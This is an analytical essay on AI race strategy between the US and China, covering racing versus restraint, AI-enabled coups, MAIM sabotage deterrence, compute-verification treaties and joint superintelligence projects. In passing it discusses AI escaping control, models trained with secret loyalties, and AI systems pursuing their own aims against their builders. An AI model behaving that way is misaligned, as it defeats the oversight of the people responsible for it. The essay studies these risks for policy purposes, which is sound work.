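Caution seems to count against a race that could end in war or in AI that nobody controls. But restraint can end in catastrophe too, if the rival goes on to win. Here is an example with invented numbers:

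| | Rival wins and rules permanently | Nobody controls AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Racing | 10% | 20% | 30% |

If a rival's permanent rule would be as bad as losing control of AI, a government that cares only about avoiding these two outcomes should race, even though racing makes it four times as likely to lose control of AI.

The rival might win whichever strategy the government chooses, so a rule of "avoid the worst case" can't decide between them. The government has to compare probabilities and decide how bad each catastrophe is. Suppose permanent tyranny is *w* times as bad as losing control of AI. If racing cuts the chance of tyranny by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of losing control by 15, it is better whenever 20*w* is greater than 15, or *w* is above 0.75. 80,000 Hours thinks stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse.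 At *w* = 2, a government should accept almost 40 extra points of risk of losing control for the same reduction in tyranny. A leader who fears the rival enough can use this argument to justify nearly any gamble, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

Amodei reasons similarly about nuclear deterrence. He grants that it might still protect a country whose rival has much better AI. But the rival might find the country's submarines, as Aschenbrenner expects, manipulate the people who operate its weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over the country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which to threaten a nuclear response. Amodei isn't sure that any of this is feasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume it's impossible.

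### When racing makes the rival's victory more likely

Racing comes out ahead in the table only because of the numbers used. A government that wants to prevent a rival's total victory should choose whatever makes that victory least likely, which may be a verified slowdown, better security at its own labs, or help for the countries the rival would have to overpower. Racing can even help a rival that learns from the leader's work, as ChinaTalk's estimates suggest Chinese labs do.

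The rival can reason the same way. MacAskill notes that failing to lock in one's values can seem morally reckless, because fascists might take over later. A fascist would feel the same about communism or liberal democracy. Chinese leaders can also read about American intentions. Amodei would help democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy in an age of powerful AI. These statements, like his phrase "eternal 1991", give the Chinese Communist Party reason to expect that an American victory would end its rule for good. Many people would welcome that, but the party would see it as the catastrophe to avoid.

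Each government's precaution threatens the other, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. Both governments would speed up even if one regime were far worse than the other, and so more reasonably feared. If either government became frightened enough, it could see even preventive war as self-defence.

Suppose that the rival responds to the race in the table by racing harder, which raises its chance of permanent victory from 10% to 20% and the chance that nobody controls AI from 20% to 25%. Those two risks now total 45%, compared with 35% for restraint. A government that treats the rival's effort as fixed will therefore race when it shouldn't. If the rival is already going as fast as it can, though, it can't respond by speeding up. It is therefore important to find out whether China really is racing, and CNAS's description of China's approach as messy suggests that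 it had not been going as fast as it could.

Caplan's work gives a further reason to doubt that one side should win outright. On Econlib he calls movement towards world government the great political danger, because totalitarian states are harder to sustain when free states exist beside them. A democracy that dominated the world would not be a world government in the usual sense, but anyone who later captured it would have no outside power to fear. Part of Caplan's reasoning may not hold after AGI, because AI systems built to keep their goals would not lose faith by looking abroad, as Soviet officials could. But a free state with its own powerful AI could still resist a totalitarian one by force.

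The same worry applies to settlements. Caplan warns on Econlib that people who want world government to handle catastrophic risks could help bring about totalitarianism. Hanson similarly objects to MacAskill's proposals because he thinks they require a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. 80,000 Hours thinks the world may need strong international institutions to manage catastrophic risks, but it agrees that a totalitarian could capture them and admits that it doesn't know how to weigh the two dangers.

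### Permanent rule by the winner's own leaders

People who favor racing to prevent a rival's tyranny tend to assume that their own side will still be a democracy after it wins. But the mechanisms that could protect a Chinese dictator would work just as well for an American one.

In a democracy, a leader who wants to seize power needs thousands of willing helpers. Amodei fears that AI will leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army on their own. The law may not offer much protection either, since he thinks the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings.

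Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A head of government might order that military AI obey him personally. Someone at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover. A race makes each of these easier because it gives officials reasons to act secretly and hastily, and leaves fewer people in control of the best AI.

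Permanent rule could also begin with measures that most people support. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to bring dangers such as widely available bioweapons, which would give governments a good reason to expand surveillance. That surveillance would also help leaders stay in office, and leaders who expected to live for centuries would have more to gain from staying. He also thinks that people who seek absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so a coup in the winning country could turn out very badly.

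If racing gives the government's side a 50% chance of winning with its AI under control, and one in ten of those victories ends in permanent rule by its leaders, the total for racing in the original table rises from 30% to 35%, the same as for restraint. This comparison favours restraint, which I have assumed carries no such risk. Courts, legislators and officers who could still refuse an illegal order are therefore part of the defence against permanent tyranny, even if they slow the national effort.

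The winner of the race could do lasting damage even without a coup. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who don't simply inherit their parents' views. A well-meaning democracy that designed its successors to share its present values might make its mistakes permanent.

### What a settlement would have to guarantee

Each side would need to know that it could still resist if the other broke the agreement, so money or a share of the world's chips would not by themselves end the fear of permanent rule. According to Amodei, defence against AI-controlled drones and cyberattacks requires AI of comparable power, so old nuclear arsenals might not be enough. A settlement would also have to stop either side from turning a small lead into a large one, or at least make sure the other side found out in time to respond.

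AI might eventually help enforce such an agreement. MacAskill imagines two countries that build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty and can verify each other's systems by examining their internal workings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that parties who disagree about values could jointly design AI systems to uphold a compromise. This would address a weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan, since China would no longer have to trust the winner to keep its word. But it requires much better methods for reading an AI system's goals than researchers have now, and the parties might need the treaty before those methods exist.

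A treaty that nobody can break is a kind of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good for an institution to resist every change except those made through approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection. Two rival powers could apply this by making a few prohibitions very hard to remove and letting everything else expire unless both renewed it. They would have the most reason to avoid dividing space early and permanently. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first might keep them indefinitely.

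The settlement would also have to ban the worst uses of AI. A ban on using AI to conquer or subvert other countries would partly address the fear of world rule, but it would not help people who already live under a dictatorship. Amodei wants an international taboo that also covers domestic repression, and would in some cases treat mass surveillance and propaganda with powerful AI as crimes against humanity. The Chinese government, which already uses AI for surveillance, would probably refuse to accept limits on domestic repression.

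An American victory might not help those people either, if the winner kept Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference. The case for racing for their sake requires the winner to intervene in China, and that prospect gives Beijing its strongest reason to resist. A narrower ban, on military and police AI controlled by one person, might have a better chance, because party leaders may fear a colleague taking sole control even if they don't fear an election.

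## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that fears a rival's permanent rule could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects before they succeed. It would then not have to win the race or trust the rival to keep a treaty. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues described in March 2025. Mazarr thinks it is probably the most widely discussed plan for avoiding war on the way to superintelligence.

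A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the rivals face the same runaway AI as everyone else. They therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control. Promises of good behaviour don't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American assurances about peaceful use would not comfort Russia.

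*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", its term for fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. A recursion could make a short lead decisive, whereas a state has much less reason to attack a rival whose lead stays small.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states could carry out the threat. The most advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most labs protect their secrets poorly, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take a state a lot of time and effort, and would badly hurt its competitiveness.

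### The escalation ladder and the rest of the plan

The possible attacks can escalate from covert interference with a project to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the racing state several chances to stop, and lets the attacker find out whether a mild step is enough before trying a harsher one.

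Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss in advance which projects would provoke an attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want inspections that could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs only consumer services. They advise states not to fortify their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Staying vulnerable is an odd recommendation for a security strategy, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly so that each would remain exposed to the other's missiles.

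The plan has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means building up economic and military strength so that no rival gets far ahead.

Nonproliferation and competitiveness are both in some tension with deterrence. Nonproliferation requires good security at the labs, but the threat of sabotage only works if a rival can see into a project and reach it. The labs would therefore need security that stops a terrorist group but not a rival's intelligence service. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, accepts that supporters of MAIM should not want labs to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Aschenbrenner wants the opposite, since security at the labs is his most urgent demand. The problem with competitiveness is that a rival may not be able to tell an effort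 to keep up from an effort to get far ahead.

### Whether states already deter one another

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that states are already approaching a position in which a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. It also argues that states should make this position more stable. A government could accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, if the US government expected China to attack American data centres, it might bury them and threaten massive retaliation.

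Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained in April 2025 that the paper blurred the two claims. Both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In his later essay, Delaney breaks the descriptive claim into three steps, with the United States in the lead, and estimates the chance of each step given the ones before it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
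- China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. This may underestimate the chance that deterrence works, because the second step requires China to attack. A fully effective threat would stop the United States from racing, as Delaney notes, and China would never need to carry it out. On the other hand, he treats whether the arrangement would last for years as a further question.

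So far, the governments show little sign of thinking in these terms. Mazarr observes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rival technology and prepare ways to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. That is probably true, but the descriptive claim also requires that political leaders would order an attack and that their rival expects them to.

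### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM plays on MAD, or mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival can see | Missiles in flight | Data centres and chips, but often not algorithms or what a model can do |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that an AI project has become an imminent threat |
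| What the response destroys | The attacker's cities and armed forces | At first, only the AI project |
| Whether the victim can rebuild | Not for a very long time | Probably, after a delay |

The differences in the table arise because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to strike first, before its rival has done any harm. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side knowing that a first strike was futile.

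Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including clear red lines, visible attacks and near-certain retaliation. They conclude that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the others. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because a state that wants to stop a project doesn't need its weapons to survive a first strike, and its sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They also argue that MAIM has to last only some years, until states can verify each other's compliance with something more stable, whereas MAD has had to work for generations.

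The part of this reply about attribution conflicts with their claim that early attacks can show a rival which actions will provoke sabotage. A victim that mistakes sabotage for a software fault won't learn this. If it realises it was attacked but can't tell by whom, it won't know whose demands to meet, and it may blame the wrong country. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Covert sabotage may therefore delay a project without deterring anyone.

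Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But an attack by the United States or China on the other's data centres would be much more dangerous, because the country attacked could respond with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses MAIM alongside a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that is closer to traditional deterrence. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This threat would protect the data centres that MAIM puts at risk. Two hostile governments might well make both threats, and then neither would know which of the other's to believe.

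### Knowing when to act

Jason Ross Arnold makes the most detailed case that states could not see enough of their rivals' AI work, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.) Suppose that American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. The United States might then attack needlessly. If the spies instead missed a powerful new model design, the United States might fail to act in time.

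Arnold thinks data centres, chips and computing power are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. This is partly why R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Research is also hard to monitor because it takes place in many labs, some spread over several sites. The spying that MAIM relies on could also raise tensions, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the rival's work.

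A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the quality of intelligence matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that the rival is attempting a recursion, and that intelligence agencies detect 80% of real attempts but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70% of alarms would be false.

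A frightened government might attack anyway. If it considers missing a real attempt ten times as bad as attacking by mistake, it should act on any alarm with more than about a 9% chance of being true, assuming the attack would work. These alarms have a 30% chance of being true, so it should act on them. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1%, about four in five alarms would be true, and the government would attack by mistake far less often.

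Mazarr reached a similar conclusion with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes war more likely, but they say that building superintelligence creates this problem with or without MAIM. States would still spy on each other, misread what they saw and consider attacking. MAIM would at least give them agreed warnings, small first steps and a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the fear of attack would go away if nobody mentioned sabotage. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. If that happened before inspections began, MAIM would make mistaken attacks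 easier to justify without making them rarer.

David Abecassis makes a related objection about red lines in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as his own view. A state can demand inspections by threatening to attack if its rival crosses a line. But if it needs inspections to tell whether the rival has crossed the line, the threat isn't convincing, so it may never get them. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage, which is fairly easy while labs are careless, and use that to move towards formal verification. This could work if the labs stay careless for long enough.

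Abecassis also thinks a recursion is far too late a point at which to draw the line. AI takes over research gradually, so a lab could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought coding agents arguably already showed the early stages of AI accelerating its own development. A rival would have found it hard to say when this acceleration became intolerable.

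In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory, which fly more cautiously because they might be shot down, even though nobody has said exactly what would provoke that. These examples show that vague threats can work, but no country needs to attack a power grid or fly into foreign airspace to run its economy. AI companies automate their research because it makes them better at their ordinary business, so they would be under constant pressure to automate a little more.

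The two sides also disagree about timing. The MIRI critic fears that a recursion could happen too fast for a rival to detect and respond to, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. Delaney notes that MAIM applies only if the speed falls within a certain range. If progress is very fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is slow, China may be able to keep up and have no reason to attack.

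Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that the most capable AI needs. Foreign governments can observe these more easily, and attacks on them are more likely to succeed. But drawing it there would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all and delay some of its benefits. The approach resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. In that proposal, the threat of attack enforces an existing agreement.

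### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Even a well-timed attack might only delay a project. Abecassis, in an essay for MIRI, points out that developers who discover interference can go back to an earlier version of their model. He also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace. He admits the sample is small. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

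They also questioned whether fear of sabotage would make a state stop. A state loses whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

The size of this problem depends on how much worse off the state would be after a failed attempt. Let supremacy be worth 1 to the racing state and a lasting balance be worth *b*. Sabotage stops the race with probability *q*, and leaves the state with the balance minus some extra damage *d*. Racing is worthwhile if

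(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) > *q* × *d*.

If the damage *d* is zero, racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to work, which is the RAND objection. If the balance is worth 0.7 and *d* is 0.05, roughly the loss of some expensive data centres, sabotage must work more than 86% of the time to deter the race. If a failed race also led to wider attacks that raised *d* to 0.3, a success rate just above 50% would be enough.

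Abecassis describes the same choice in terms of deterrence theory. "Denial" deters by making an action likely to fail, and "punishment" by making the actor worse off even if it succeeds. MAIM begins as denial, which theorists often consider more stable than punishment. But if sabotage isn't reliable, MAIM has to rely on threats of punishment at the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

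Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined racer. The threat makes the racer spend money and time on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. It could also push the racer away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. A state that hides its work, refuses to negotiate and continues despite several warnings reveals its intentions, and others could "then justifiably consider sober next steps". Here they concede part of the objection, since those steps would presumably be more violent.

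Fear of losing control of AI strengthens the case for deterrence. Suppose the racing state values supremacy at only 0.8 on average, because its AI might escape. If it values the balance of power at 0.7 and the damage from sabotage is 0.05, sabotage needs to work only about two times in three to deter it. Root's model of the race similarly suggests that shared dangers, such as misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

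### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

An attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war worse than losing the race. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear strategy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage American AI would be a bluff.

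Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American warning as evidence that vague deterrence works. If it works, such warnings may protect American data centres as well as power stations. A state that wanted to race could therefore use ordinary deterrence to prevent the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the attacker would start with small steps and that public opinion would change. Few people today would call a large training run an act of aggression, but few in 1930 would have believed that peace could depend on the threat of mutual destruction. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. A country in danger of permanent subjugation might well agree, though the country it attacked probably would not.

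The RAND authors add that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could use it to block the attack. A state racing to build superintelligence would therefore have good reason to hurry and to hide its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove that danger unless it also reassured Russia.

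### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would keep up in AI, watch other countries' progress closely, and hide, disperse and fortify its own infrastructure so that a first strike would fail. It would also prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

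He can recommend this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, with no single moment at which one country could disarm the others. If he is right, a hidden and well-protected data centre isn't especially threatening, but it would be what a rival feared most if recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within months. Amodei's report in September 2026 that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer doesn't settle the question, but it makes gradual progress a less safe assumption.

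Frelinger and Mueller's April 2026 plan also favours resilience, and adds defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Like Mazarr, they draw on the features of the Cold War that made attacking first pointless.

Such defences may be enough if nuclear weapons remain effective. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. But Rendall and colleagues warn that an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list deterrence as an alternative to racing, but only after cooperation and qualified with "perhaps".

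### What deterrence assumes about value

MAIM can deter a state only if the state would rather live with a lasting balance than gamble on supremacy. In the formula above, deterring a state that values the balance at 0.95 instead of 0.7 does not require the threat of wider war. Sabotage that does only 0.05 in damage is enough if it works just over half the time. If the state values the balance at only 0.2, sabotage that does the same damage must work about 94% of the time. A state that finds coexistence intolerable has little to lose by racing, even if sabotage returns it to coexistence.

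The two sides may value the balance differently. The state that is behind would probably lose otherwise, so a balance looks good to it as long as it expects the balance to last. The leader, however, has to give up a real chance of winning. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States would lock in the current distribution of power and abandon a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. MIRI's critic doubts that either country is satisfied with things as they are. But Delaney thinks that most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about supremacy, and that the United States could achieve most of its aims even if China also remained a great power.

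Delaney compares three outcomes for someone deciding whether to support MAIM: a nuclear war that MAIM sets off, a successful joint slowdown, and an American race that China does not oppose. The value of the slowdown is the chance of solving the alignment problem with extra time, multiplied by the value of a future shared with China. The value of the race is the chance of solving it without that time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

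Suppose those chances are 80% and 50%, and an American-dominated future is worth 1. If a shared future is worth 0.7, the slowdown is worth 0.56 and the race 0.5. MAIM is then the better choice unless it brings more than about an 11% chance of a nuclear war, counting such a war as worth nothing. At 0.9 for the shared future, it could bring up to a 31% chance of war and still be better. At 0.6, the race is better even if MAIM carries no risk of war at all. (All these numbers are invented, and they favour racing by assuming that the race itself could not lead to war.)

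These judgements lead to opposite advice about American data centres. Someone who thinks a shared future would be nearly as good as one the US controlled should want them built in remote places where China could attack them. Someone who would hate to see China control a large part of the future should want them hardened and the US to threaten severe retaliation for any attack.

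## Negotiated limits, joint projects and sharing agreements

Two governments that fear each other's data centres could agree to open them to inspection instead of preparing to attack them. They might limit how powerful anyone's AI may become, or build the most powerful AI together. They might also leave development unrestricted and agree in advance how to divide the benefits. A single treaty could combine these approaches, but each raises different problems of trust.

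### Two designs for a verified limit

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the most detailed plan for a slowdown. The group calls it Plan A because it is their recommendation rather than their prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would forbid the runaway progress that would come from AI automating AI research. Companies would publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Several companies in several countries would reach roughly the same level of AI capability. If the deal broke down, the computing power each side had added under it would be destroyed.

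Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes a deal that would start with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, finding the existing ones, and moving nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Only a few companies design or make these chips, so inspectors could track each new one from the factory to a licensed site. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would lead to most of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips.

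The two governments then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts, and set vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause continues. Kokotajlo thinks the economy might still double every year during the pause, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036 or 2037.

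*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes halting AI progress, possibly for decades. It would ban new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Smaller runs would be free of controls, and companies could keep using existing models. The ban would cover new models trained on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was already public in January 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

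A limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough for inspectors to interview.

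Plan A would publish the research that MIRI's draft would outlaw. Publication makes dangerous practices easier to spot, but a secret project could also learn from it. A ban avoids that problem, but inspectors would have to detect forbidden research, which is much harder than detecting a data centre.

Both plans start with the United States and China and then bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years. Under their plan, members would deny chips to states that stayed out, impose sanctions on violators and, as a last resort, disrupt forbidden projects. This last step resembles the sabotage in MAIM, except that the members would have agreed on the rule beforehand.

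### Whether inspectors could catch cheating

Inspectors would have to establish that the declared chips are used only as their owners say, and that there are no undeclared ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it.

Some verification could begin at once. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Checking what the chips are computing without learning a company's secrets is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that this looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They would install monitoring devices in each data centre and build a shared facility, checked by both sides, that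 could analyse confidential records without revealing them. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost under $10 billion.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust a great deal, including the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying, and that, by the project's own assessment, much of the essential work is behind schedule or has not started. In June 2026, researchers were still being asked in a working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, whether they agreed on the aims of verification and the threats it should address. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology is one or two years away. That may be right for the devices, but each government would also need time to become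 confident that the other had not tampered with them.

Some chips would stay hidden whatever the inspectors did. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. Scher and colleagues warn that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. I think each is right about its own plan. Under Plan A, the lawful projects keep improving, so a secret project with a small, fixed stock of chips falls further behind. Under a halt, the lawful projects stop improving while the secret one slowly improves its algorithms, so a long halt needs better detection than a slowdown does.

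Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a different weakness in Plan A. The world would keep accumulating chips during the deal, and Kokotajlo thinks there might be 10 or even 100 times more computing power by the time it collapsed. The race would then resume at a much more dangerous speed. If the original race was 99% likely to kill everyone, this could add little risk. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented runaway progress, a failed deal could leave the world much worse off than no deal.

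The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each government would hold a switch that could destroy the chips its rival had added since the deal. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bloodshed.

The threat to destroy a rival's chips would be most believable early on. By the mid-2030s the chips would be doing most of the world's work, and a government that carried out the threat would expect to lose its own. It might well tolerate minor violations, and a rival that knew this could commit many of them. Each side would also want to hide enough spare chips to survive the loss, which is what the inspectors would be trying to prevent.

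The deal proposed in Plan A might not last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before tensions over Ukraine undid them, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. That is one reason Plan A favors making quick use of the time the deal provides over stopping for 50 years. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20% chance that the deal, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does.

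### Who would govern the limit

A body that could inspect and shut down every large data centre would be useful to a tyrant, so both plans try to avoid creating such a body. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the others monitor it. MIRI's draft puts the United States and China in charge of an executive council that can admit other members.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to the fear of surveillance by listing what Plan A would regulate. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and submit to inspections, none of which involves watching ordinary people. But the list also includes software that would let either China or the United States halt the chips at any time, which is a much greater power than inspecting factories.

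Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse a system for monitoring chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive as long as the agreement stays narrow. Caplan worried that people would accept too much central power to escape a catastrophe, and the draft agreement centralizes some power for that reason. Countries outside the council might find rule by two superpowers objectionable in itself. Astral Codex Ten describes their role in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who receive a share of the wealth in return.

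The LessWrong critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see one another's computing power but gives them no procedure for making decisions. A reply on behalf of the plan says that governments would have to handle problems case by case, that this would still be better than the status quo, and that the project would welcome a better structure.

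The gap would matter as soon as the two governments disagreed about raising the ceiling. Chinese evaluators might judge the next generation of AI safe while American evaluators don't. If both governments must consent, the ceiling stays where it is, which is the safer default, but either side could then withhold consent to extract concessions on trade or Taiwan. If neither has a veto, the less cautious government determines how fast both proceed.

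### Building the most powerful AI together

Under a limit, each country keeps its own projects and so has opportunities to cheat. A multinational consortium would reduce those opportunities by pooling the members' chips and researchers and dividing control of the system, so that no member could run it alone. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal of this kind by Goldstein and Salib, in which major powers that might otherwise race each other would develop frontier AI together.

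Forethought compares this to the early members of the European Union, which gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war among themselves less likely. Merging made it costly for members to leave, but the United Kingdom still left. A country that left an AI consortium would take researchers who knew how to build the system, so the consortium would still need inspections and chip controls.

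The partners could go further and build a single "consensus" superintelligence with aims both had approved. Its task could be as narrow as enforcing a treaty. In Forethought's version, the United States and China create an impartial military that is strong enough to punish violations and is run by AI systems bound to uphold the deal.

Whoever captured a world police force strong enough to enforce the rules would rule the world, which has long been a good reason not to create one. Forethought suggests that AI could remove this problem, because the two sides would design the enforcer's motives together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check.

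A joint project would need methods for reading an AI system's goals, which researchers still lack, and an international body would know no more about this than the companies do. The project would reduce the danger of rivalry, but it could still lose control of the AI it built, with no rival system to restrain that AI. If each government relied on its own AI to help with the design, those systems might also serve their own aims at both governments' expense.

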